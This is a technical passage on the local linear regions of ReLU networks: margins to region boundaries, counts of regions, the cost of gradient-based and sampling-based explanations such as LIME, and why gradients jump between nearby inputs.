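The Euclidean margin is 0.071, the distance to the edge where $z_2 = 0$. Any input change shorter than that, in any direction, leaves the coefficients unchanged. The distance to a unit's edge depends on the size of the unit's gradient as well as its value. For example, $u_1$ is further from zero than $z_1$, but its edge is nearer because its gradient is larger.

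Only the smallest distance in each column is fully reliable. The distance for a later unit is calculated with the earlier units' states held fixed, but one of those units may switch first. This can't affect the smallest distance, because no unit switches before the input has moved that far.

A margin is also in the units of the features, so if a pipeline standardises the features, the formula gives a margin in standard deviations. For their image experiments, Lee and colleagues had divided every pixel value by 0.3081, so they multiplied the margins by the same number to return to the original scale. If the features have different standard deviations, one should instead convert every $g_j$ to the raw features, in the same way as the coefficients, before taking the norm. Even then, a single distance that mixes pounds of income with years of age means little to a reader, and a separate range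 for each feature is easier to use.

### Searching along one direction

A binary search can find how far a single feature can move before the input leaves the region. The search increases the step until the activation pattern changes, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the longest step known to stay in the region and the shortest known to leave it. This works because the region is convex, so an input that has left it along a straight line cannot re-enter it further along that line.

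In the example, increasing $x_1$ from 1 by a step of 1, with $x_2$ fixed at 0.9, leaves the region, as do steps of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A step of 0.0625 stays inside. Repeatedly halving the interval between 0.0625 and 0.125 then converges on 0.1, the step at which $u_2$ switches on. Each test requires one forward pass and a comparison of two patterns, but no gradients of hidden units. Lee and colleagues continued until the uncertainty was below $10^{-7}$.

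Searching in both directions for both features shows that $x_1$ can vary between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.5 and 1.0. Lee and colleagues plotted such ranges, one for each time step and channel, for a recurrent network that identifies speakers from recordings of Japanese vowels. For a credit model, the equivalent would be a table of how far each of an applicant's details could change before the coefficients might change.

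These ranges are valid only when one feature changes at a time. The input $(0.92, 0.98)$ lies within both of them, but it is outside the region because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$. The linear model predicts 3.04 there, while the network outputs 2.80.

A guarantee that covers changes to several features at once requires a whole ball around the input to fit inside the region. This is easy to check for an $\ell_1$ ball, because the region is convex and therefore contains the ball if it contains the ball's corners. The corners are the $2D$ points reached by moving a single feature up or down by $\epsilon$. The $\ell_1$ margin is therefore the smallest of the single-feature distances, 0.1 in the example. Finding it for an image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 1,568 searches, two per pixel.

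An $\ell_\infty$ ball allows every feature to change by up to $\epsilon$ at the same time. At each corner of the ball, every feature has risen or fallen by $\epsilon$, so there are $2^D$ corners, or about $10^{236}$ for the same image, which is too many to check. The dual-norm formula avoids checking them all because each unit has one worst corner, which can be found from the signs of its gradient entries. But the formula needs the gradient of every hidden unit, which takes more computation than the gradient of the output.

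### Larger sets with the same gradient

The margin is only a lower bound on the distance at which the coefficients change, because neighbouring regions can have the same coefficients, as in the example from Stargalla and colleagues.

Lee and colleagues call a largest connected set of inputs with the same gradient a "complete linear region". Hanin and Rolnick call it a "linear region", and use "activation region" for the inputs that share an activation pattern. They show that each linear region is a union of activation regions, apart from boundary points. A linear region can contain several activation regions when a whole layer is off, or when the weights happen to give two neighbouring activation regions the same function. For typical weights, however, most activation regions have different gradients, so the margin usually doesn't underestimate the distance to the edge of the linear region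 by much.

The larger sets, each made up of all the inputs that share one linear function, need not be convex. Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2023) point out in *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that they may not even be connected. A one-input version of their example is $\max(0, \min(x + 1, 1 - x))$, whose graph is a triangular bump between $-1$ and $1$. The slope is zero at $x = -2$ and at $x = 2$, but the output rises to 1 between them. The linear model is therefore guaranteed to hold between two inputs if they have the same activation pattern, but not if they only have the same coefficients.

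### Margins of an ordinary image classifier

Lee and colleagues measured margins on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their baseline was an ordinary network with four hidden layers of 300 ReLU units each, which classified 98% of the test images correctly. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a change of one grey level in an 8-bit image was $1/255$, or about 0.0039.

| Position among the 10,000 test images | $\ell_1$ margin | In grey levels | Euclidean margin |
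|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.0022 | 0.6 | 0.0003 |
| Median | 0.0053 | 1.4 | 0.0006 |
| 75th percentile | 0.0106 | 2.7 | 0.0013 |
| Largest | 0.0866 | 22 | 0.0091 |

The corners of an $\ell_1$ ball are single-feature changes, so the $\ell_1$ margin is the smallest change to any one feature that reaches the region's boundary. For the median image, changing the most sensitive pixel by two grey levels, which no one would notice in a picture of a digit, is enough to leave the region. For a quarter of the images, one level is enough.

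The 10,000 test images also lay in 10,000 different regions. Lee and colleagues counted the different activation patterns, which gives an upper limit on the number of complete linear regions among the images, and the different sets of output gradients, which gives a lower limit. Both counts were 10,000, so no two test images had the same linear model. An explanation for one handwritten 7 was not exactly right for any other 7 in the test set. In the small OpenBox networks, by contrast, half of the images had the same coefficients as their nearest neighbour.

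The margins describe the worst case, so they may look more alarming than they are. A two-level change to a different pixel may leave the pattern unchanged. The worst change may also be impossible, because the definition allows a black pixel to become darker than black. A realistic range for images would exclude directions that lead outside the permitted pixel values. The $\ell_1$ and Euclidean margins ranked the images in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98, so either can be used to identify the inputs whose explanations are most fragile.

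### What the number of regions shows

Much of the research on linear regions has counted them, originally as a measure of how complicated a function a network can compute. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ activation patterns. For a single hidden layer of $m$ units and $n$ input features, the exact count is known if the hyperplanes have no special alignment:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}.$$

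A single layer with $m$ units and $n$ input features can create at most $2^m$ linear regions when $m \le n$, and close to $m^n / n!$ when $m$ is much larger than $n$. For deeper networks, according to *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, the maximum typically grows polynomially with width but exponentially with the number of layers and input features.

Networks do not come close to the maximum in practice. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for random weights and biases, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

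$$\frac{(TN)^n}{n!}$$

if the network has at least as many units as features. The constant $T$ depends on the size of the units' gradients and on how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear except through its effect on $T$. Goujon and colleagues find the same pattern for a wide class of activation functions: under reasonable assumptions, the expected number of regions along a line grows at most in proportion to depth times width times the number of linear pieces in the activation.

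A unit creates many regions only if it switches on and off repeatedly as the input moves. Its value before the ReLU must then cross zero many times, which requires either very large gradients or gradients that fit together precisely. Random weights rarely produce this, and Hanin and Rolnick argue that gradient descent has difficulty learning it.

The theorem does not guarantee that $T$ stays small during training, so they tested this. In two-dimensional slices through the input space of small MNIST networks, the number of regions began at about $N^2/2$, dipped slightly, then recovered and stayed near that level for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then tried to increase the number by training a network of 96 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The network started with about 4,600 regions and ended with no more than a small multiple of that, far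 fewer than $2^{96}$, which is about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

"Few" is relative, though, because these slices have two dimensions and an MNIST image has 784. For a single layer of 1,200 units, as many as the network of Lee and colleagues had in total, the formula above gives almost all of the $2^{1200}$ conceivable patterns, or about $10^{361}$. Nearly all of these regions would contain no image that anyone will ever classify. Lee and colleagues object to counting regions over the whole space because such counts miss the structure of the data.

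A large number of regions does not show that the regions are small. A network of 784 units, each of which switches when a different pixel passes 0.5, has $2^{784}$ regions among the possible images, but each region is a cube half as wide as the full range of pixel values. An image with random pixel values is still only about 0.0006 from the nearest boundary on average, because at least one of its 784 pixels is almost certain to be very close to 0.5. Most of the other pixels could change much more without crossing a boundary. The margin therefore reflects how many boundaries are near the input, and it can be tiny even when the region is wide in most directions.

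This fits the distances measured in Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper. During MNIST training, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed roughly between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$, where $N$ is the number of units. They used random points with the same mean and variance as the training images, and got similar results with real images. For 1,200 units, this range is 0.0003 to 0.0013, and Lee and colleagues found a median of 0.0006. The comparison is loose because it sets an average against a median, but it suggests that the range gives a quick estimate for fully connected networks of this kind, with the distance roughly halving when the number of units doubles.

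Region counts are useful for explanations when they are taken close to data. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) gives an upper limit on the number of regions in a small ball around a data point. If $C$ units might switch somewhere in the ball, the ball contains parts of at most $2^C$ regions, so if $C$ is zero it lies in a single region. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) counts regions along closed paths that join a training image to slightly shifted copies of itself, which keeps the paths near realistic images.

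The training method also affects the number of regions. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, trained the same small network in several ways and counted the regions in a plane through three images of different classes. On MNIST, ordinary training with labels produced 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy. SimCLR, which uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar outputs for altered copies of an image, produced 4,297 regions and 84% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, training with labels produced 78,178 regions and SimCLR produced 8,080.

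Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that bringing the altered copies together makes them share activation patterns, which merges regions. Their result qualifies Hanin and Rolnick's conclusion that the number of regions depends mainly on the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick varied the labels, learning rate and initial weights, but always trained with labels.

### Measurements on larger networks

Exact margins are hard to compute for large image classifiers, and Lee and colleagues did not try to compute them for images of 299 by 299 pixels. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, instead measured how far an image can move before the linear prediction is clearly wrong. One of their networks was ResNet-50, a widely used piecewise linear image classifier with 50 layers. They moved each of 1,000 photographs by increasing amounts in 2,048 random directions and compared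 the network's internal features with the values the gradients predicted. They recorded the first distance at which the predicted change was off by more than 10% in size or direction.

For ResNet-50, the median distance was a root-mean-square change of 0.15 grey levels per pixel. Storing a picture with whole-number grey levels introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 levels. The linear model of a photograph is therefore typically inaccurate even for changes as small as this rounding error. The measurement used the 2,048 features just before the final layer, so the prediction for a single logit could fail at a somewhat smaller or larger distance.

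The prediction failed at much smaller changes in the direction to which the features were most sensitive. For at least half of the photographs, it failed at the smallest change tested, 0.0066 grey levels per pixel, or a Euclidean distance of 0.01 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The prediction is exact inside a linear region, so these photographs must have Euclidean margins below 0.01. The real margins are probably much smaller, because ResNet-50 has millions of ReLU units and a 10% error may build up over many boundaries.

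The linear model can also remain a good approximation well beyond the margin. Szymkowiak and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and Wu that the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions. Their own experiments with residual networks of 8 to 218 layers suggest the same. Before training, the distance at which the prediction failed shrank in proportion to depth, much as one would expect if each added layer brought more boundaries. After training, the distance was almost the same at every depth, although the deepest network had many times more units than the shallowest.

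## The cost of computing or fitting a local linear model in many dimensions

Computing the gradient of one output takes little computation, however many features the input has. The work of fitting a linear model to samples or finding the margin grows with the number of features. This hardly matters for a table with ten columns, but the colour images in Lee and colleagues' largest experiment had 299 by 299 pixels and three channels, which gives $D = 299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ features.

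### One backward pass

In the MNIST network from the previous section, computing the gradient of one logit takes about as many multiplications as a forward pass. The network has 784 inputs, four layers of 300 units and ten outputs. A forward pass takes 508,200 multiplications, one for each weight. The backward pass from one logit goes through the same weight matrices in reverse and takes 505,200. The number of features affects only the size of the first matrix, which the forward pass also uses.

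Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*. Their result covers any program built from additions, multiplications, exponentials, logarithms and ReLU, each counted as one operation. Running the program and its backward pass together takes at most five times as many operations as running the program alone, whatever the number of inputs. Forward-mode differentiation instead carries the derivatives with respect to all the features along with every intermediate value, and its worst-case number of operations grows in proportion to $D$.

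The gradient of each output takes its own backward pass, so 1,000 logits take 1,000 passes. Explaining one class against another takes only one pass, because the difference between two logits is a single scalar.

The guarantee covers the vector that the software returns, even where that vector is not a true derivative. When some units are at exactly zero, the derivative may not exist. Bolte and colleagues prove that deciding whether it exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

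### Finite differences and least squares

Someone who can only query the network, for example through a company's web service, cannot run a backward pass. They can instead raise one feature at a time by a small step $h$ and compute

$$w_k \approx \frac{f(x + h e_k) - f(x)}{h},$$

where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This takes $D + 1$ evaluations, one for the original input and one for each feature. For the MNIST network that is 785 forward passes, or about 399 million multiplications, to get what one backward pass provides. For the colour image it is 268,204 forward passes. If each took a millisecond, the explanation would take four and a half minutes.

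A third method is to change many features at once at random and fit a linear model to the results. The model has $D$ coefficients and an intercept, so it needs at least $D + 1$ samples. *From Horner's rule to neural networks* (2026) explains that a linear fit with fewer samples than unknowns can have infinitely many exact solutions. A common choice is the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but in many dimensions it is a poor substitute for the gradient. With 1,000 random directions inside one linear region of the colour image, this solution would reproduce all 1,000 outputs perfectly, but its squared length would on average be only $1{,}000/268{,}203$, or 0.4%, of that of the true coefficient vector. A perfect fit is therefore evidence for the linear model only if there are more samples than unknowns.

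With enough samples there is also a large system of equations to solve. Put the samples in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives the normal equations, which *Numerical Matrix Decomposition* (2021) derives:

$$A^\top A\, v = A^\top y.$$

The matrix $A^\top A$ has a row and a column for every feature. For the colour image, it has about 72 billion entries, which take up 288 GB as 32-bit numbers. Iterative solvers can run without storing it, but they have to go through the samples repeatedly. Finite differences avoid the problem because each evaluation isolates one coefficient.

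| Route | Forward passes for the colour image | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | one backward pass |
| Finite differences | 268,204 | one subtraction and division per feature |
| Least squares | at least 268,204 | a system with a 288 GB matrix |

### How far away to sample

Finite differences and least squares also require choosing how far from the input to sample. Both recover the exact coefficients, apart from rounding error, if the samples stay within the input's linear region, but samples outside it mix in the coefficients of other regions.

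In the worked example, the coefficient of $x_1$ at $(1, 0.9)$ is $-2$, and estimating it with a step of 0.05 gives exactly that value. A step of 0.2 gives $-1$ because it crosses the boundary at $x_1 = 1.1$, beyond which the slope is 0. A step of 0.2 in the other direction gives 0 because it crosses into a region where the slope is $+2$. Each estimate is the average slope along the step, so a step that crosses a boundary mixes the slopes of two regions. Someone interested in changes of 0.2 may well prefer these averages, but they are not the coefficients of the local linear model at the input.

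Very small steps also make the estimates inaccurate, because a computer stores a limited number of digits. Suppose a logit is about 10 and a coefficient is 1. A step of 0.005, close to the median $\ell_1$ margin of the MNIST network, changes the logit by 0.005. In 16-bit half precision, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so the computed change is either 0 or 0.0078 and the estimated coefficient is either 0 or about 1.6. In 32-bit precision, rounding the two outputs changes the estimated coefficient by at most about 0.0002, which is harmless. But if the region were so small that the step had to be one millionth, the error could be nearly as large as the coefficient. Running the network in 64-bit precision reduces the error, if the user can choose the precision. The backward pass avoids this problem because it never subtracts two nearly equal outputs.

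In many dimensions, it is hard to keep random samples inside the linear region. Noise with a standard deviation of one grey level per pixel is invisible, but it moves the colour image by a Euclidean distance of about 2, because the changes add up over 268,203 values. At least half of the photographs tested on ResNet-50 had margins below 0.01.

No single distance suits every input. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, note that an input can lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, so the distance needed can be arbitrarily small, and it cannot be calculated without access to the network's weights. Their method, OpenAPI, uses log-odds, which are linear within a region, to build systems with more equations than unknowns. Such a system normally has an exact solution only if all its samples share one linear model, so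 finding a solution confirms that the samples were close enough. Cong and colleagues prove that the resulting coefficients are exact with probability 1. The method still takes more than $D + 1$ queries, and a computer can check that a solution is exact only to within rounding error, which becomes harder as the samples get closer together.

A wide radius can also change which features appear important. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree used the first three features to split the data into six groups, and a different set of three features determined the label within each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group. With the default radius, LIME mostly selected the features that separated the groups, even where other features determined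 the label locally. For one of these points, a radius ten times smaller recovered the three locally important features. The default-radius result still describes the forest, but at a larger scale than the point's immediate surroundings.

### How many samples are enough

Having $D + 1$ samples is enough only if they all lie in one region and rounding is negligible. When the samples cover several regions, the fitted coefficients depend on which samples were drawn. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives bounds on how many samples the coefficients need to stabilize for two methods that add Gaussian noise to the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at the noisy inputs. C-LIME, a simplified LIME for continuous features, fits a linear model to the outputs there. With unlimited samples, the two methods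 give the same coefficients.

For SmoothGrad, the average is within $\epsilon$ of its limit with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of gradients $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge C \left(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{D}{\delta},$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient norm and $C$ is an unspecified constant. For the fitted model with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the corresponding condition on the number of evaluations is

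$$n \ge C\, \frac{D \ln(D/\delta)}{\min\left(\epsilon\sigma^2,\ \epsilon\sigma^3/\lVert x\rVert,\ \lVert x\rVert,\ 1/\sigma^2\right)^2}.$$

The important difference between the two bounds is the factor $D$, which appears because a gradient contains $D$ numbers while an evaluation returns one. With $\delta = 0.05$ and everything else fixed, increasing the number of features from 11 to 268,203 multiplies the first bound by about 3 and the second by about 70,000.

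These are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough. They also rest on different assumptions, so their ratio doesn't measure a speed-up. The SmoothGrad bound requires a bounded gradient, which any ReLU network has because it has finitely many regions. The bound for the fitted model requires outputs between $-1$ and $1$, which holds for a probability but generally not for a logit. Still, the number of samples for an ordinary fit must grow at least in proportion to $D$, because solving for its coefficients takes at least $D + 1$ samples.

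Agarwal and colleagues ran much smaller experiments, using one simulated dataset with 2 features, one on online shopping with 11 and one on company bankruptcy with 15. Their networks had two layers of ten units with ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. About 100 samples were enough for the two methods to agree closely, and SmoothGrad's explanations of neighbouring inputs stopped getting closer to each other at about 200. For 15 features, 100 samples is more than six times the minimum of 16, so the result gives no reason to expect that a few hundred would be enough for an image.

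The bound for the fitted model also did not match the measured effect of the noise. The bound grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, but in the experiments the two methods agreed after fewer samples when there was less noise. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. The methods needed more samples to agree on a less accurate version of the bankruptcy network, so the number needed depends on the network as well as on $D$.

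### How LIME reduces the number of features

LIME can explain an image with a few thousand evaluations because its features are patches rather than individual pixels. A segmentation algorithm forms the patches by grouping similar neighbouring pixels. A feature is 1 if its patch is present and 0 if LIME has replaced it with a reference, such as black, a blurred copy or the patch's average colour. An image with 40 patches needs 40 coefficients and an intercept instead of 268,204 numbers.

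Each coefficient then estimates the effect of removing a whole patch, so it cannot show whether one pixel in the patch raises the score while another lowers it. The coefficients also depend on the reference that replaces the removed patches. If the reference is black, removing a black patch changes nothing, so the patch seems unimportant even if the classifier relies on it.

The samples are also far from the original image. LIME keeps or removes each patch with equal probability, so a typical sample lacks half of them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the distance from the image to LIME's samples was about 0.7 times the image's Euclidean length on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A fit over such distances cannot recover the coefficients of one linear region, but it may be more useful than those coefficients to a reader who wants to know which parts of the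 picture matter.

For tables, where each column may be meaningful by itself, LIME can shorten the explanation by selecting a few features and fitting a linear model to only those. It often selects them with LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets many coefficients to zero. The usual algorithm adds features one at a time. It starts with the feature most correlated with the output and increases its coefficient until another feature is equally correlated with the remaining error, then adds that feature and continues in the same way.

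Feature selection makes the explanation easier to read but still requires samples. It also turns small numerical differences into all-or-nothing ones, so if two features are almost equally correlated with the output, a slightly different set of samples can change which one is selected.

### When repeated runs disagree

A backward pass gives the same coefficients each time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. LIME draws new random samples on each run, so it can give different explanations of the same prediction.

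In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) measured how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees and ran LIME 100 times on one test case, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting five features in each run. LIME selected only three features consistently, and their order varied.

They then tried a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements in each of 24 hours. LIME treats these as 600 separate features, so 1,000 samples provide fewer than two per coefficient. To compare the feature lists from 20 runs, they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear on either list. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no features in common.

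| Features on the list | LIME, first patient | LIME, second patient | S-LIME, first patient | S-LIME, second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

For lists of one feature, the average index is the proportion of pairs of runs that agree. Two runs of LIME on the first patient gave the same most important feature only 37% of the time, which a doctor could not tell from a single run.

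S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a statistical test to the selection. Whenever the algorithm is about to add a feature, it tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of samples. If the test is inconclusive, S-LIME increases the number of samples from $n$ to

$$n' = n \left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_p$ is the standardised gap between the two candidates and $Z_\alpha$ is the gap required. With $Z_\alpha = 1.645$, an observed gap of 0.5 calls for about 11 times as many samples. Two features with equal effects would call for an unlimited number, so the user sets a maximum, which was 100,000 for the sepsis network. The stability in the table therefore came at up to 100 times the original cost.

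The disagreement comes from estimating many coefficients from few samples and then keeping only the top-ranked ones. ReLU boundaries do not cause it, since neither a random forest nor this recurrent network is a ReLU network.

Tan and colleagues found that the weights LIME gives to its samples also cause instability. They ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, using classifiers that included ResNet-18, a piecewise linear network, and compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each run. With the default kernel width for images, $\sigma = 0.25$, the Jaccard index between these lists was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. Two random lists of 20 patches from an image with 40 would score about 0.33.

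One formulation of LIME gives a sample with $m$ missing patches the weight $e^{-m/\sigma^2}$. At the default width, one missing patch reduces the weight to about $10^{-7}$. If an image has 20 patches, a typical sample is missing ten and has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Only about one sample in 50,000 is missing fewer than two patches, so the data have almost no influence on the fit. LIME's penalty on large coefficients then pushes all the coefficients close to zero, and their ranking depends mostly on chance.

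GLIME addresses this by drawing samples near the image from the start and weighting them equally. One version, GLIME-Binomial, converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows, while another adds Gaussian noise. Both gave stable rankings with 200 to 400 samples. But under the formula for GLIME-Binomial, the default width gives each patch a probability of only about $10^{-7}$ of being removed. Taken literally, this means that 400 samples of a 40-patch image would almost always be 400 copies of the original, and their agreement would give no information about the patches. The results at larger widths are better evidence, and GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples than LIME there too.

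Tan and colleagues also prove bounds on the number of samples needed. With $d$ patches, and leaving out the terms for accuracy and confidence, the bounds are of order $d^9\, 2^{8d} e^{8/\sigma^2}$ for LIME and $d^5 e^{4/\sigma^2}$ for GLIME-Binomial. At the default width, the exponential factor in the second bound is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. These bounds explain why LIME needs more samples than GLIME-Binomial, but they are useless for choosing how many to draw. It is better to repeat the explanation with several seeds and increase the number of samples until the results agree.

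### The gradient of every hidden unit

Even with full access to the network, the margin is still slow to compute. The formula from the previous section divides each hidden unit's value by the norm of its gradient, and backpropagation needs a separate backward pass to get each unit's gradient, or 1,200 passes for the MNIST network.

Lee and colleagues found a way to compute all these gradients using only forward passes. They run the network once on the input $x$ to get each layer's mask. Then they build a frozen copy with the same weights and biases, but with these masks replacing the ReLUs. A unit that was on at $x$ passes every value unchanged in the copy, even a negative one. The frozen network is linear everywhere and identical to the original inside the region around $x$.

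The next step is to feed it a vector of zeros, which gives each unit's constant term. Feeding it the unit vector $e_k$ gives the constant plus the unit's derivative with respect to feature $k$. Subtracting leaves the derivative. For the worked example at $(1, 0.9)$, where all units except $u_2$ are on, the results are:

| Input to the frozen network | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
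| $(0, 0)$ | $-1$ | $0$ | $-0.5$ | $-2.2$ | $-1$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $0$ | $1$ | $-1.5$ | $-0.2$ | $-3$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $0$ | $-1$ | $2.5$ | $-2.2$ | $5$ |
| Second row minus first | $1$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $2$ | $-2$ |
| Third row minus first | $1$ | $-1$ | $3$ | $0$ | $6$ |

The last two rows contain the gradients of all four hidden units, such as $(-1, 3)$ for $u_1$, and the output's coefficients, $(-2, 6)$. The output for the zero vector is the intercept, $-1$. The gradients and coefficients are finite differences with a step of 1, but the frozen network has no boundaries to cross, so the large step causes no error and the step size doesn't matter.

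The method takes $D + 1$ inputs, which a graphics processor can handle as one batch. For a fully connected network, multiplying the masked weights layer by layer gives the same gradients. This multiplication is inefficient for convolutions because it requires writing each one as a huge matrix, whereas the frozen network can use the ordinary convolution code.

### Expected and measured speed

To estimate the saving, Lee and colleagues count each multiplication of a whole batch by a weight matrix as one step and assume that working in parallel costs nothing extra. With $M$ hidden layers, their method takes $2M$ steps, $M$ to record the pattern and $M$ for the frozen network. Backpropagation handles the units one after another. A unit in layer $i$ takes $i$ steps forward and $i$ back, so a network with $N_i$ units in layer $i$ takes

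$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} 2iN_i$$

steps. For the MNIST network, this is $2 \times 300 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 6{,}000$ steps, against 8 for the frozen network.

Lee and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 12 times, rather than 750. They timed a complete training step on a batch of images, both with the ordinary loss alone and with an added term that depends on the gradients of all the hidden units.

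| Training step | Time | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 1.29 ms | 1 |
| All gradients, by backpropagation | 311.85 ms | 242 |
| All gradients, by frozen network | 26.67 ms | 21 |
| Gradients for 3 random features, by frozen network | 2.98 ms | 2.3 |

The count of 8 against 6,000 also leaves out some of the work in a training step, such as updating the weights. More importantly, a batch of 785 inputs takes more arithmetic than a single input. The frozen network takes about 400 million multiplications per image, while the 1,200 backward passes take about 300 million, not counting their forward passes, so the frozen network saves little or no arithmetic. It is faster because a graphics processor processes one large batch much more efficiently than a long series of small jobs.

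For the colour images, even this method is too slow to use routinely. The 268,204 inputs would take up another 288 GB of memory in a single batch. Splitting them into smaller batches and keeping only a running sum of squares for each unit would reduce the memory needed, but each image would still need 268,204 forward passes. The $\ell_1$ margin would take 536,406 binary searches, each with many forward passes. Lee and colleagues judged exact margins at this size impractical without a cluster of graphics processors.

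Training needs only the average squared gradient norm over the hidden units, which can be estimated from a few randomly chosen features. The method adds up the squared derivatives of all the units with respect to those features, multiplies the total by $D$ and divides by the number of features chosen. In the worked example, the squared gradient norms of the four units add up to 18. The first feature alone gives an estimate of $2 \times 7 = 14$ and the second gives $2 \times 11 = 22$, which average 18. The estimate is unbiased (right on average), but a single estimate can be far off.

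Using $D'$ features requires $D' + 1$ inputs to the frozen network instead of $D + 1$. On MNIST, three features gave accuracy and margins comparable to those from the full calculation. For the colour images, Lee and colleagues used 360 features, 120 per channel.

The shortcut cannot certify the margin of a particular input. The margin depends on the unit with the nearest boundary. If the random sample omits the features that most affect that unit, the shortcut underestimates the size of its gradient and therefore overestimates the margin.

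## Why gradients jump when predictions barely move

The margin measures how far an input is from the nearest edge of its linear region, but not how much the coefficients change at that edge. The output is continuous across the edge, but the gradient jumps. A simple formula gives the size of a single jump. The reason trained networks give such different gradients for similar inputs is less clear, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

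### The jump at one boundary

Suppose an input crosses the boundary of hidden unit $j$ and no other unit switches. While the unit is off, it contributes nothing to the output. Once it is on, it contributes $c_j z_j$, where $c_j$ is the output's sensitivity to the unit (the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_j$). At the boundary $z_j$ is zero, so the contribution starts from zero and the output has no gap. But the gradient of the contribution is $c_j \nabla z_j$ from the start, so

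$$\nabla f_{\text{on}} = \nabla f_{\text{off}} + c_j \nabla z_j.$$

In the worked example, $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$ has gradient $(1, -1)$, and the backward pass gave a sensitivity of $-4$ for this unit. Switching the unit on changes the coefficients from $(2, 2)$ to $(2, 2) - 4\,(1, -1) = (-2, 6)$. The network outputs 2.998 at both $(0.999, 1)$ and $(1.001, 1)$, but the coefficient of $x_1$ is $2$ at the first input and $-2$ at the second.

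The jump in the gradient is always perpendicular to the boundary, so the slope along the boundary stays the same. Raising both features by one unit moves the input parallel to the line $x_1 = x_2$ and raises the output by 4 on either side. Two explanations can therefore give each feature a different weight but still give the same effect for some combined changes.

The size of the jump is $|c_j| \lVert \nabla z_j \rVert$. The margin does not depend on $c_j$, so a small margin alone does not prove that an explanation is unstable. For example, the unit $u_2$ switches on at $x_1 = 1.1$ and changes the coefficients from $(-2, 6)$ to $(0, 6)$. If its output weight were 0.01 instead of 1, the boundary would be in the same place but the new coefficients would be $(-1.98, 6)$, a negligible change. One backward pass gives $c_j$ for every hidden unit, which can be combined with the hidden-unit gradients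 already computed for the margin to find the jump at the nearest boundary.

Wide networks show the same thing on a larger scale. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analyse an untrained network with one input and one hidden layer, in which each unit switches on as $x$ passes its threshold $b_i$. The slope at $x$ is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on:

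$$f'(x) = \sum_{i:\, b_i < x} w_i.$$

Crossing a boundary adds one random weight to the slope. If there are $N$ units and the weights have variance $1/N$, crossing $k$ boundaries typically changes the slope by $\sqrt{k/N}$. Increasing the number of units from 200 to 20,000 puts the boundaries about a hundred times closer together and shrinks each jump from about 0.07 to about 0.007, but crossing 1% of the boundaries still changes the slope by about 0.1.

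### Close in value, far apart in slope

Two functions can have almost the same values everywhere and very different slopes. Take $f(x) = x$ and add a triangle wave that moves between $-0.001$ and $0.001$ with a slope of $5$ or $-5$. The sum never differs from $x$ by more than $0.001$, but its derivative switches between $6$ and $-4$ every $0.0004$.

Consider the function $x$ plus a triangle wave of height $h$ and slopes $\pm s$, which repeats every $4h/s$. Making $h$ smaller brings the function closer to $x$ but leaves its slopes unchanged, so two functions can be arbitrarily close in value and still have very different slopes. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proves more generally that taking the gradient amplifies a function's high-frequency components.

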